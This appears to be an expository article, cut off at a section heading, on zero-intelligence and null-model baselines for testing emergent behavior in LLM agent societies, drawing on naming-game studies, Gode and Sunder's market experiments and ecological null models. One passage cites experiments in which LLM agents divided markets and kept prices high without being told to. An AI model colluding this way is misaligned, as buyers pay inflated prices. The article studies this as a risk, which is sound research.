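# Zero-intelligence baselines for claims about emergent behavior in AI agent societies

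## What a baseline of mindless agents can and cannot test

Researchers who simulate groups of large language models (LLMs) often report that the group does something nobody told it to do, such as cooperate, keep prices high, or settle on a shared norm. A zero-intelligence baseline checks such reports by rerunning the simulation with agents that choose at random, or by a very short rule, to see whether the same behavior appears. Economists introduced the method in 1993 to study markets. Applied to LLMs, it helps separate what the models contribute from what any agents would have produced in the same setting.

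Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of 24 agents that all used the same LLM would settle on a shared name. Their program repeatedly drew two agents at random and had each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its own last five rounds, and the prompt never mentioned a wider population. With three of the four models, the whole group had converged on one letter by about the fifteenth round of play across the population.

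Whether mindless agents reach agreement depends on the rule they follow. Agents that draw one of ten letters at random each time match one time in ten, no matter how long they play, and the chance that all 24 name the same letter at once is about 1 in 10²³. But Ashery and colleagues also simulated a simple agent from older work on this "naming game". It keeps a list of words and, when it speaks, says one of them at random. If the listener has that word too, both agents delete all their other words; if not, the listener adds it. Groups of these agents also reach full agreement, along a curve close to that of the language models. So a group can agree on a name without any reasoning or any notion of what a convention is.

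### Agents, societies and emergence

A language-model agent is a program in which an LLM repeatedly reads a situation and chooses an action. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that writes the prompts, keeps the memory and carries out the choices. This division is convenient for building a baseline, because one can replace the model with a random number generator and leave everything else unchanged.

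An agent society is a group of such agents whose actions affect one another over many rounds. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the term for systems with individual objectives, rules, autonomy and scale, and they think no existing system has all four. The naming groups don't meet the requirements for objectives and scale. Most published experiments study societies only in the first, looser sense.

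Emergent behavior is a group-level pattern that arises from local interaction rather than central instruction. Definitions vary, and much writing about LLMs uses "emergent" for any ability that appears suddenly as models get bigger, which is a different subject. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) require at least that the system allow a shorter description that still predicts what it will do, just as one can forecast the flow of a fluid without tracking its molecules. The naming groups plausibly meet this requirement. Once one letter dominates a group, knowing that letter is enough to predict nearly every later choice, and the 24 separate memories add almost nothing to the prediction.

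Krakauer and colleagues warn that a group pattern alone does not establish emergence in systems such as brains, economies and LLMs, which have already absorbed a great deal of structure from their surroundings. One also has to describe the local mechanism. In a group of LLMs, the order may have been inside every agent before the agents met. The warning matters less for fluids, because molecules are simple and any complicated order must come from how they combine.

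A baseline is the result that a simpler comparison system gives in the same setting. A null model is a process that keeps chosen features of a system and randomizes the rest, to show what appears without the mechanism in question. Researchers often use the two terms as synonyms, and Bausman objects to this in *Modeling*. Testing against a null model is a way to find out whether a process caused a pattern, whereas measuring departures from a baseline is a way to find out how much each of several processes contributed, which takes more evidence. Researchers who confuse the two end up treating the simple model as true until somebody refutes it.

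A zero-intelligence agent picks at random among the actions its constraints allow, with no memory, learning or aim. The name comes from trading programs that Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder wrote. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that, with one line of code ruling out only loss-making offers, the programs realized about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as human traders.

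### The comparison agents

Between a coin toss and a full society of LLMs there are several stopping points. In order of complexity:

- Random choice: the agent picks any action with equal probability.
- Random choice within constraints: the agent picks at random among the actions that its budget or the rules permit, which makes it a zero-intelligence agent.
- A fixed rule: the agent follows a script that no experience changes, such as always taking 15 units from a common stock.
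- A rule-based learner: the agent adapts by a short rule, such as repeating whatever paid last time.
- The same language model with interaction removed: the model answers the same kind of prompt, but no other agent's choices reach it.

In the naming game, the constraints don't help agents agree, because every agent can always choose any of the ten letters. Zero-intelligence agents agree no more than one time in ten on average, and neither do agents that each stick to their first letter. Agreement appears only with the learner, so this convention seems to need some memory of what other agents said.

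The outcome still depends on the details of the learner. In a two-letter version of the game, Ashery and colleagues found that an LLM agent with a single round of experience kept its letter after a match 99.4 percent of the time and changed it after a mismatch 97.3 percent of the time. This resembles a simple rule in which an agent keeps its letter after a match and otherwise takes its partner's. Yet a population that followed this rule exactly would never agree, because when an agent on Q meets an agent on M, they swap letters and the number of agents on each letter stays the same. Agreement has to come from longer memory or from occasional departures from the rule. A researcher who tried only this learner would conclude that simple rules cannot produce a convention, although the word-list agent shows that they can.

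### Three claims in one report

"The agents spontaneously developed a convention" can mean that a group pattern occurred, that interaction among the agents caused it, or that it reveals something about how the agents reason or what they are disposed to do. Reports mix these meanings, but each needs its own comparison.

Random choice or a null model can test whether an apparent pattern is just chance. The answer is obvious when 24 agents settle on one letter, but less so when the data are noisy. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) examines LLM agents playing a networked Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player never earns less by defecting, although everyone earns more if all cooperate. It measures how closely the rise and fall of cooperation followed that of human players in an earlier experiment. Two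 fluctuating curves can resemble each other by accident, so the paper compares the match with a null model that keeps the distribution of cooperation rates but not their order in time.

To show that interaction caused a pattern, researchers can remove the interaction. Ashery and colleagues did a version of this by asking agents with empty memories to choose a letter, and the results depended on which letters were offered. Given the whole alphabet, both single agents and groups overwhelmingly picked A, so interaction explains little about that choice. Given only Q and M, single agents built on one of the Llama models chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but groups of them settled on M more often than on Q. This is evidence that interaction had an effect, though testing agents with empty memories is a limited form of isolation. When the same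 model was shown two mismatches in one order, it chose M 84.8 percent of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Interaction supplied the histories that triggered this asymmetry in the groups, but the asymmetry is a property of the single agent, and a researcher could find it by giving one agent invented histories with no partner present.

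Mindless agents are best suited to testing the claim about reasoning or dispositions, which is also the claim most likely to fail. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, placed 540 agents from three model families in groups of four, where each agent drew on a common stock over eight periods. In all 45 groups that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stock finished at exactly 30 units. Downes and colleagues call this result "convergence on an attractor, not evidence of coordination". The refill rule explains it. When a group asks for more than the stock holds, the stock falls to zero, and the rule then restores a tenth of the 300-unit capacity, which is 30. Scripted agents that took any amount above a certain threshold also reached 30 within two to four periods.

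The same experiment also produced a result that the refill rule cannot explain and that, unlike the figure of 30, is a finding about the agents. In one condition, each agent had to keep a private reserve above zero, which required taking at least 13.75 units per period on average. Of the 60 Claude agents in this condition, 13 went bankrupt, having taken an average of 13.4. They could have avoided bankruptcy, because the program granted every request in full and no agent's takings affected another's solvency. Downes and colleagues suspect that the agents were acting out the restrained, cooperative role suggested by the written scenario and missed the one constraint that could remove them from the game. They concede that their pilot cannot rule out other explanations.

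### Emergent without being intelligent

A pattern is still real when mindless agents reproduce it. The word-list agents form a convention without any central instruction, and "this group says M" describes them as well as it describes the LLM groups. Their agreement is emergent by any of the definitions above, but it is not evidence for or against intelligence or intent. If reasoning agents and rule-followers would each converge in 95 runs out of 100, seeing a group converge would not change the odds of its being one kind or the other.

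Downes and colleagues argue that emergence is easy to produce, citing Conway's Game of Life, in which four rules about cells on a grid produce shapes that travel across it. They grant that LLM populations have emergence in this sense but deny that it amounts to cooperation or norm enforcement, which by their definition can exist only among parties with something to gain by acting against the group. Readers who define cooperation by behavior alone will not accept this demanding definition. On either definition, the group curve by itself cannot show what the agents want.

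A match with mindless agents does not show that the LLM agents are mindless, because different decision rules can lead to the same group result. In the cooperation experiment, the LLM agents' cooperation curve fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. But on a grid-shaped network, individual cooperation rates varied less among the agents (standard deviation 0.069) than among the human players (0.170), and the agents responded differently to their neighbors' choices. Some of the agreement on the curve comes from selection, since Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues picked the model for these runs because it came closest to the human average out of nine. Adding agents with no strategy can also make a simulated society look more human. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with coin-flippers, the correlation with the human curve rose from 0.62 to 0.74 on one of the fixed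 networks, although it fell when the network changed every round.

If the mindless agents fail to reproduce the pattern, then the particular rule they followed was not enough to produce it. The AI agents' pattern might come from reasoning, but it might also come from a slightly better rule or from memory of similar experiments in the training data.

### Four views, and what depends on them

Researchers disagree about which explanation to expect. Some attribute the result to the rules of the setting. Sunder, for example, believes a market's rules let traders capture most of the possible gains from trade, almost regardless of who is trading. Another view, which grew out of ecology, is that the conclusion depends on the choice of null model, because whatever the researcher holds fixed may already contain the mechanism in dispute. Ashery and colleagues argue that interaction creates new behavior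 that no agent shows on its own. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argue that the agents repeat their training data, or at least that nobody can rule this out as the source of the reported behavior.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is an important problem but deny that it accounts for their findings. Van Duijn and colleagues raise the same concern beyond naming games, about a simulation of up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, where some agents became farmers, miners and guards. Nobody scripted those roles, but the training text surely describes them many times.

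More than one of these views can be right about the same experiment. In the naming game, simple rules are enough to produce agreement, repeated play brings out the bias toward M, and that bias presumably comes from training.

These differences matter in practice when judging risks. Collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level, is a commonly listed risk of agent societies. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which LLM agents divided markets without being told to, and conclude that aligning each agent separately does not guarantee an aligned population. Whether that is the right conclusion depends on the baseline. If random traders under the same market rules produce equally high prices, retraining the model will not lower them, and a regulator would do better to change the rules. If prices rise only when agents can observe one another's choices, restricting what they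 observe may help. If a single agent with no information about its rivals already sets a high price, monitoring messages between agents will find nothing. Buyers pay the high price in all of these cases, so a match with random traders is not evidence that the market is safe.

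## The view that the rules produce the result: zero-intelligence traders

The best evidence for the idea that a setting's rules produce the group's behavior more than its agents do comes from markets. Economists have tested the idea there since the 1960s, and markets suit these tests because success is easy to measure. A researcher can assign each buyer a private value and each seller a private cost, calculate the best possible result in advance, and then measure how close students or random number generators come to it.

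### Random shoppers and classroom traders

Textbooks assume that consumers choose whatever satisfies them most, and use this to explain why people buy less of a good when its price rises. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker replaced these consumers with ones who choose at random among the things they can afford, and demand still fell as the price rose.

This follows from the arithmetic of a budget. Suppose a shopper with 100 dollars buys a random quantity of coffee, anywhere from none to as much as the money allows, and spends the rest on other things. At 5 dollars a bag, the limit is 20 bags and the average purchase is 10. At 10 dollars a bag, the limit is 10 and the average is 5. In general, a random shopper with income M buys M/(2p) bags on average at price p. A single shopper will still buy more after the price doubles about one time in four, but these cases average out across thousands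 of shoppers. Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational," and Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, stresses that he claimed a reliable downward slope only for the market as a whole.

In Vernon Smith's market experiments, also from 1962, students traded directly with each other. Standard theory instead assumed an auctioneer who calls out prices and adjusts them until supply equals demand, and only then lets anyone trade. Each buyer held a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller held a card showing the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Students shouted offers across the classroom, and each pair that made a deal dropped out. As Smith repeated the session with the same cards, prices quickly approached equilibrium, the point where the supply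 and demand curves cross. In *Asset Market Experiments*, Choo quotes Smith recalling that he assumed this was an accident and tried again with another class and different numbers.

Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, count Smith's finding among the most important in experimental economics. The finding also suggested that the trading procedure matters. Edward Chamberlin had run a similar classroom market in 1948, but his students met at random and haggled in pairs, without public offers. Gjerstad and Shachat note that prices were volatile and that the students captured only a fraction of the possible gains.

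### How a continuous double auction works

Smith's procedure is a form of the continuous double auction, which most modern financial exchanges use in some version. In the laboratory it runs like this:

1. Each buyer has a private value, the most that a unit is worth to that buyer. Each seller has a private cost.
2. At any moment a buyer may announce a bid, or a seller an asking price (an "ask").
3. A new bid counts only if it is higher than the best bid so far, and a new ask only if it is lower than the best ask so far.
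4. When a bid meets or exceeds an ask, the two traders exchange one unit at the price of whichever offer came first.
5. The trade cancels all other offers, and bidding starts again for the remaining units.
6. When time runs out the period ends, and in the next period everyone gets the same values and costs back.

In an example market, 11 buyers and 11 sellers can each trade one unit. The buyers' values and the sellers' costs both run from 0.75 to 3.25 in steps of 0.25, so supply and demand cross at a price of 2.00. The buyer with a value of 2.50 opens with a bid of 1.40, and the buyer with a value of 3.25 raises it to 1.90. A seller with a cost of 1.00 then asks 1.70. That is below the standing bid, so the two trade at 1.90. The buyer gains 1.35 and the seller 0.90, for a total of 2.25. This total is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only determines how the two split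 it.

Allocative efficiency is the sum of all such gains as a share of the largest possible sum. Here the largest sum is 7.50, which the market reaches when the six buyers with values of 2.00 or more buy from the six sellers with costs of 2.00 or less. It doesn't matter who trades with whom among those twelve, because the total depends only on their values and costs. The market loses efficiency when a profitable trade never happens, or when someone outside the twelve (an "extra-marginal" trader) trades.

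### The 1993 experiment

Gode and Sunder combined Becker's random choice with Smith's auction partly by accident. After the 1987 stock market crash, which the press blamed on computer trading, Sunder taught a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. The students first traded with one another by keyboard, and prices settled in the low eighties, near the theoretical range of 82 to 86. They then wrote programs to trade for them, which had little in common with one another or with how the students had traded by hand. Prices started near 100 and moved into the same range, though with more volatility. The students then asked Sunder for a program to compete against, and he and Gode wrote the one-line random strategy.

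Traders who place random orders were not new. *Econophysics* (2009) traces them to models by Stigler in 1964 and Garman in 1976. What Gode and Sunder added was a controlled comparison with people, which they published in 1993 as *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the design. Each market had 12 traders, and prices could run from 1 to 200. Graduate business students traded in periods of four minutes. In the computer markets, which ran for 30 seconds, the software picked traders at random to make an offer. Gode and Sunder repeated the comparison under five different supply and demand schedules, with these results overall:

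| Traders | How they choose a price | Efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained random traders | Any whole number from 1 to 200, with equal probability | 90 percent or less | Very volatile, with no movement toward equilibrium |
| Random traders who may not trade at a loss | The same, except that buyers never bid above their value and sellers never ask below their cost | Close to 99 percent | Less volatile, and nearer equilibrium toward the end of each period |
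| Business students | Their own judgment | Close to 99 percent | Quickly reach equilibrium and stay near it |

The two kinds of random trader differ only in the no-loss constraint, so any gap between them comes from that constraint. The random traders with the constraint differ from the students in everything we would call intelligence: memory, learning, strategy, and the wish to make money. The constraint raised efficiency by about nine percentage points or more, and the students' intelligence added almost nothing to that. Gode and Sunder concluded that human motivation and cognition have at most a second-order effect on efficiency. They had not expected this, and by Sunder's account they spent months looking for a software bug that would explain it.

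The students and the random traders did differ on one measure. Gode and Sunder recorded how far each trader's profit was from what that trader would earn at the equilibrium price, and this gap shrank slightly from one trading day to the next among the students but not among the random traders. The students' improvement must therefore depend on memory or strategy.

### Why the no-loss constraint does so much

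For a market to be efficient, traders must do more than refuse losses; something must also bring the right buyers and sellers together. In the 11-by-11 market, if each buyer traded with the seller whose cost equals the buyer's value, all 22 traders would trade and nobody would lose, but the total gain would be zero. Tubaro gives a five-unit example in which a pairing without losses realizes only 33 percent of the possible gains.

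The constraint helps because it ties a trader's offers to what the good is worth. A constrained buyer with a value of 3.25 bids 1.63 on average, while one with a value of 1.00 bids 0.50. Since the auction gives priority to the highest bid, it tends to select the buyers who value the good most, and for the same reason it tends to select the sellers with the lowest costs. Unconstrained traders' bids don't depend on their values, so the auction can't select traders this way, and given enough time, all of them trade. In the 11-by-11 market this would reduce efficiency to zero, because the 11 values and the 11 costs both add up to 22.00. How badly unconstrained traders do therefore depends on how many extra-marginal traders the researcher includes.

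Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?*, distinguished three kinds of waste in the auction and examined which rules prevent or reduce each. First, traders may accept deals that lose money, which the no-loss constraint prevents. Second, traders who could both profit may fail to agree, which becomes less likely with each extra round of bidding. Third, an extra-marginal trader may displace someone who should have traded. Ladley explains that public offers, binding contracts and priority for the best price make such displacement less common but can't eliminate it.

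Displacement does little harm because the likely mistakes are small. If the buyer at 1.75 displaces the buyer at 2.00, the total gain falls from 7.50 to 7.25, an efficiency of 96.7 percent. If the buyer at 1.00 displaced the buyer at 3.25, efficiency would drop to 70 percent, but the buyer at 1.00 can profit from only one of the eleven sellers, the one with a cost of 0.75. Suppose that seller may ask anything up to 4.00, and compare one random ask with one random bid. The buyer at 1.00 bids at least the ask about 1 percent of the time, and the buyer at 3.25 about 30 percent of the time. For the buyers at 1.75 and 2.00 the figures are 9 and 12 percent, so those two change places often. Gode and Sunder describe this as an inverse relationship between the size of an efficiency loss and its probability, and they show that it depends on the values and costs of the extra-marginal traders.

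A small model shows how bad market outcomes can get. Suppose one buyer has a value of 1, one seller has a cost of 0, and an unlimited number of other sellers each have a cost of 0.50. In each round, everyone names a random price, with asks running up to 1, and the market matches the highest bid against the lowest ask. With so many sellers at a cost of 0.50, one of them always asks almost exactly that.

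- The cheap seller gets the sale by asking less than 0.50, provided the buyer bids at least that much. The probability is 3/8 in each round.
- Somebody in the crowd gets the sale if the cheap seller asks more than 0.50 and the buyer bids at least 0.50. The probability is 1/4.
- Otherwise there is no deal, and everyone tries again.

The cheap seller therefore makes 60 percent of the sales, each producing a gain of 1, and the crowd makes 40 percent, each producing a gain of 0.50. Expected efficiency is 80 percent. Sunder reports a minimum of about 80 percent for a more general version that also has extra buyers. If an official allocated goods by decree, efficiency would have no such minimum, and the total gain could even be negative.

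### Effects that look like strategy

Random traders reproduce other features of human markets besides efficiency. In laboratory markets with people, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price affects the market, although in theory it should make no difference because nobody needs to trade at prices that high. Economists had attributed this to traders changing their tactics, but Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that random traders account for many of the same departures from theory. Ladley counts five of the seven effects that earlier work had identified.

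A price ceiling can lower prices even when traders don't react to it. With asks running up to 4.00, a random seller with a cost of 1.00 asks 2.50 on average. A ceiling of 2.50 cuts this average to 1.75, so deals happen at lower prices. Random traders no longer match human traders when the ceiling arrives after the market has settled. Human traders then ignore it, because they already know roughly what the good sells for. Random traders don't know this, so their asks would fall as much as if the ceiling had been there from the start.

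The rules can also supply some of the memory that the traders lack. In the basic auction, each trade cancels every outstanding offer, but on most exchanges unfilled offers stay in an "order book" until someone accepts or withdraws them. Ladley describes simulations by Bollerslev and Domowitz in which the book could hold between one and six offers on each side. With a larger book, the same random traders produced less volatile prices and completed deals faster.

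### Random orders on the London Stock Exchange

Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, extended random trading from laboratory markets to real ones. Their agents are simpler than Gode and Sunder's because they have no values or costs, and so no losses to avoid. Impatient agents place "market orders", which trade immediately at the best available price. Patient agents place "limit orders", which wait in the order book at a stated price. Orders and cancellations occur at random times. Agents place market orders at an average rate μ and limit orders at a rate α for each unit of price, and they cancel waiting orders at a rate δ. Every order has the same size σ.

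From these quantities the model predicts the average spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices:

spread = (μ/α) × f(σδ/μ), where f(x) is approximately 0.28 + 1.86x^(3/4)

Roughly speaking, impatient orders use up the offers nearest the middle and widen the gap, and patient orders fill it in again.

Farmer and colleagues measured these rates for eleven stocks over 434 trading days between 1998 and 2000, a record of about six million orders and cancellations. The formula's predictions explained 96 percent of the variance in actual spreads across the stocks. A second formula explained 76 percent of the variance in how fast prices wander. They had built the model before looking at the data, and their only free choice was the range of prices within which to count orders.

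The 96 percent is impressive for a model without any strategy in it, but it describes only differences among eleven stocks' long-run average spreads. The model doesn't try to forecast when a stock's spread will widen. It also takes its order rates from real traders, so if they become impatient for strategic reasons, their strategy affects the model through μ. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that they explain prices given the flow of orders and leave the harder job of explaining the flow for later. Prices in their model also reverse direction too predictably, which would create easy profits that don't exist in the real market. *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility* (2007) reports that in the London test the model captured how spreads change with order flow, but not their absolute size or the shape of their distribution.

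### Whose rule is the no-loss rule?

Market rules can explain the efficiency only if the no-loss constraint is one of those rules. Gode and Sunder thought it was. They called it "market discipline" and argued that an exchange can't let people make deals they can't settle.

Tubaro objects that this confuses what buyers can pay with what they are willing to pay. A buyer who has 10 dollars and values a good at 3 could bid 7 and still pay. An exchange would have reason to refuse a bid of 11 but not a bid of 7, which it couldn't know was a mistake. Becker's shoppers obeyed a true budget limit, whereas Gode and Sunder's traders obey a stricter constraint. Gjerstad and Shachat add that a real market could enforce this constraint only by interrogating buyers about their values, searching them for cash and confiscating the excess. They classify it as individual rationality, meaning that an agent takes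 part only in trades that leave it no worse off. They also point out that Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter had proved a closely related theorem in 1975. If agents propose random trades but never ones that would hurt them, they eventually reach an allocation in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

Tubaro finds a second piece of hidden rationality in the rule that traders with several units had to trade the most profitable one first. The auction doesn't require this order, and this order helps the best trades happen early.

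These objections seem right that "zero" intelligence is an exaggeration and that traders in any real market impose the constraint on themselves. But they don't weaken the result much, because declining to lose money falls far short of maximizing profit. Sunder himself now describes the constraint as a very weak form of individual rationality. In a simulation, the programmer decides whether the software or the agents enforce it. Avoiding losses is a rule of the setting, and no credit to the agents, unless the software accepts loss-making offers. This is worth checking before comparing random traders with, say, language models in a double auction.

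### Prices are a harder test than efficiency

Random traders' prices converge within a trading period but not from one period to the next. In the 11-by-11 market, the first deal can happen at any price between 0.75 and 3.25. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade early and leave, so the range of possible prices shrinks, and the last deal of the period is usually near 2.00. Gode and Sunder counted this narrowing as convergence. But the next period begins with the full range again because random traders don't learn, whereas people start it close to where they left off.

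Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, measured the narrowing of prices over 1,000 periods of random trading in a market with an equilibrium price between 55 and 60. The variance was 531 for all prices and 152 for the last price in each period.

Then they prevented this narrowing by having the software pass each used private value or cost to another trader, so supply and demand never ran down. Random traders' prices no longer converged at all. Over about 1.5 million trades, the price variance stayed near 675 and the average price was 78, well above equilibrium. But when 16 Caltech students traded in the same market, without knowing that values and costs were being reused, their prices settled. The variance fell from 85.5 in the first hundred trades to 6.5 in the last 93, and the average price fell from 81 to 63. People must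 therefore have some way of finding the price that random traders lack, a difference that the apparent match in the 1993 experiment had concealed.

Even in an ordinary market, random traders can miss the equilibrium price. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that their average price can be well off when the supply and demand curves are not mirror images of each other, and that probability theory predicts by how much. In an extreme case, six buyers each value the good at 2.00, and eleven sellers each have a cost of 0.50. With five more sellers than buyers, competition should push the price down to 0.50. But random sellers never ask less than 0.50 and nearly always ask more, so the average price must be higher. If bids and asks meet one at a time, and either is equally likely to come first, the average is 1.25. The average doesn't get closer to 0.50 as the period goes on, because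 the traders who remain are identical to those who have left. Yet the market is perfectly efficient once all six buyers have bought, since every possible deal produces the same gain of 1.50.

Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a minimally adaptive trader called ZIP, for "zero intelligence plus". Each ZIP trader has a profit margin and adjusts it a little after each offer it observes. A seller raises its margin after seeing a deal at a higher price than its own, and cuts it when buyers are getting the good for less elsewhere. In the example with eleven sellers, the five who can't find a buyer would keep cutting their margins and push the price down toward 0.50. ZIP traders came closer to the human data than zero-intelligence traders did.

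In 1998 Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut went further and gave traders beliefs. A seller in their model looks at earlier bids, asks and deals, and estimates the chance that a buyer would accept each possible price. It then asks the price with the highest expected profit, which is the price minus the cost, multiplied by the chance of acceptance. Suppose a seller with a cost of 1.00 thinks it has a 90 percent chance of selling at 2.00 and a 30 percent chance at 2.50. It will ask 2.00, because its expected profit is 0.90 at that price and only 0.45 at 2.50. Buyers choose their bids in the same way, by estimating the chance that a seller would accept each one.

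Gjerstad and Shachat compared a later version of this model with random traders and with people, using the standard deviation of prices within a period. The median was 8.53 for random traders, about five times the 1.74 for belief-based traders and the 1.70 for people. The figure for people is slightly low because it leaves out their first five periods, when they were still learning.

The traders that do match people on prices only track recent offers and respond to them, without any theory of what their rivals are thinking. If a group's prices converge from one period to the next, the group has probably learned something from the market, but we can infer little else. Farmer and colleagues recommend working upward in this way, starting with zero intelligence as a benchmark and adding a little intelligence at a time, whereas economists have usually started from perfect rationality and worked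 down.

Gode and Sunder's claim about efficiency has held up better than their claim about prices, but it requires that traders refuse losses, that the auction favor the best offers, and that there be time for repeated bidding. Ladley also cites later work in which efficiency dropped when traders could take part in several linked markets at once. Where the conditions hold, random traders already reach close to 99 percent efficiency, so better traders can barely improve on that. Prices are therefore more useful for judging whether a new kind of trader is intelligent, especially whether it opens each period near the previous period's closing price.

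## The view that the null model decides the verdict: the dispute in ecology

Gode and Sunder's critics asked whether the no-loss constraint belonged to the market or to the traders. Ecologists have argued over a similar problem since the 1970s. They wanted to know whether competition decides which species live together on an island. They couldn't rerun the colonization of an archipelago without competition, so they compared real islands with randomized ones. Different ways of randomizing gave different answers, and much of the dispute is about which way is fair.

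Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, traces the method to a simpler puzzle about genera, which are groups of closely related species. Islands usually have fewer species per genus than the mainland, and ecologists took this as a sign that close relatives compete and push each other out. But any small sample has fewer species per genus. Suppose a mainland has ten genera of five species each, and ten species reach an island at random. On average they will belong to 6.9 genera, so the ratio falls from 5 species per genus to about 1.45 without any competition. Once ecologists corrected for this, they found that islands had slightly more species per genus than expected by chance, the opposite of what competition theory predicts.

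### Birds that never meet

In 1975 Jared Diamond described the land birds of the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea. Collins and colleagues (2011) put the data set at 147 species on 50 islands. Diamond explained which species lived on which islands by "assembly rules" based largely on competition. His best-known rule is that some pairs of species never share an island. Ecologists call such a pair a checkerboard because the two species occupy separate islands, like the black and white squares.

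Connor and Simberloff (1979), in *The assembly of species communities*, replied that each of the rules was a tautology, a triviality, or a pattern that species would form if they were scattered at random. They argued that ecologists must reject the hypothesis that each species colonized the islands at random and independently of the others before crediting competition.

A simple calculation supports their argument. Suppose two bird species each live on five of ten islands, chosen at random. There are 252 ways to choose five islands out of ten, and only one consists of the five that the other species left empty. The chance of complete separation is therefore 1/252, or 0.4 percent, and a naturalist who had studied only these two species would have good reason to suspect competition. But 100 such species form 4,950 pairs, of which about 20 (4,950/252) would be completely separated by chance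 on average. The standard deviation is about 4.4, so any count from 11 to 28 would be unremarkable. Even without any competition, a naturalist could easily find 20 pairs of species that never share an island, and think of a plausible story about food or nesting sites for each.

Diamond and Michael Gilpin answered in 1982 with a long list of objections. One, known as dilution, was that counting all pairs together can hide competition among the few that live in similar ways, because most pairs, such as a kingfisher and a pigeon, would not be expected to exclude each other. Suppose the 100 species fall into ten groups of ten similar species. Only 450 of the 4,950 pairs are then similar, and chance should separate about 1.8 of them. If competition raised this number to 10, the total for the archipelago would be about 28, which is still within the normal range. But among the similar pairs alone,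 10 would be more than six standard deviations above the expected number.

Connor and Simberloff found only slightly more exclusive pairs among the birds and bats of the West Indies than their random model produced. Alatalo (1982), in *Bird Species Distribution in the Galapagos and Other Archipelagoes*, thought that this small difference might include many real cases of competition.

### Randomizing by swaps

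The ten-island calculation treats all islands as equally suitable, but a large island usually has room for more species than a small one. Some birds are also far more widespread than others. Connor and Simberloff wanted their random archipelagos to preserve both differences.

Ecologists record such data in a presence-absence table, with one row for each species and one column for each island. A cell contains a 1 if the species lives on the island and a 0 if it doesn't. Each row total is the number of islands that species occupies, and each column total is the number of species on that island. Connor and Simberloff compared the real table with random tables that had the same row and column totals.

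Gotelli (2000), in *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns*, produced such tables by repeated swaps. The program picks two species and two islands at random and looks at the four cells where they cross. If each island has exactly one of the two species, and not the same one, the species change places:

| | Island 1, before | Island 2, before | Island 1, after | Island 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
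| Finch A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Finch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four cells are arranged any other way, the program leaves them alone and picks again. After a swap, each finch still occupies as many islands as before and each island still has as many species, but the finches have different neighbors. A thrush on island 1, for example, used to share the island with finch A and now shares it with finch B. Gotelli's program made 1,000 swaps to move the table far from the real one, then recorded a new random table after each further swap.

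To compare the tables, a researcher needs a measure of how separate the species are. One measure is the number of checkerboard pairs. Another is the C-score, which multiplies the number of islands where only the first species of a pair lives by the number where only the second lives, then averages the products over all pairs. If two species each live on five islands, the pair scores 25 if they share no islands, 9 if they share two, and 0 if they share all five. If hardly any random table scores as high as the real one, the researcher concludes that the species are more separate than expected by chance.

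Sometimes no swap is possible. If one species lives on islands 1, 2 and 3, another on islands 1 and 2, and a third only on island 1, no other table has the same totals. There is then no other table to compare with the real one, so the test can't detect a pattern, whatever produced it.

### The Narcissus effect

Diamond and Gilpin's most lasting objection was that competition could have shaped the totals. A species may be rare because a stronger competitor has driven it off most islands, and an island may hold few species because the residents keep others out. A null model that copies these totals from the real table also copies some of the effects of competition. Robert Colwell and David Winkler named this the Narcissus effect in 1984.

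Suppose two finch species could each live on all ten islands if the other were absent. Finch A is stronger and excludes finch B from nine of them, while B holds the tenth and keeps A out. Without competition there would be 20 finch populations, so competition has eliminated half. A null model that keeps the row totals (the number of islands each species occupies) places A on nine islands and B on one, independently and at random. B then lands on the one island without A in 1 case out of 10, so the researcher reports that the pattern is consistent with chance.

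Keeping the column totals can weaken the test even more. Suppose instead that the finches divide the ten islands five and five. If the null model keeps only the row totals, complete separation has a probability of 1/252. But every island has exactly one finch species, so if the model also keeps the column totals (the number of species on each island), the finches are separate in every table it can produce, and the probability is 1. The same data therefore give strong evidence of competition under the first model and none under the second.

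McClain (2007) quotes Colwell and Winkler as concluding that biogeographers only ever test whether a pattern differs from what "a particular model of the world" produces, not whether it differs from randomness in general.

Giving up the totals creates the opposite problem, which the ecologist J. Bastow Wilson called the Jack Horner effect. If a null model ignores real differences between species, data will look structured even when they contain no interaction. In one analysis of desert rodents, the null model implicitly treated all species as equally widespread. Gotelli reports that the patterns were no longer statistically significant when other researchers put in the species' actual frequencies and geographic ranges.

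### Nine null models, one set of finches

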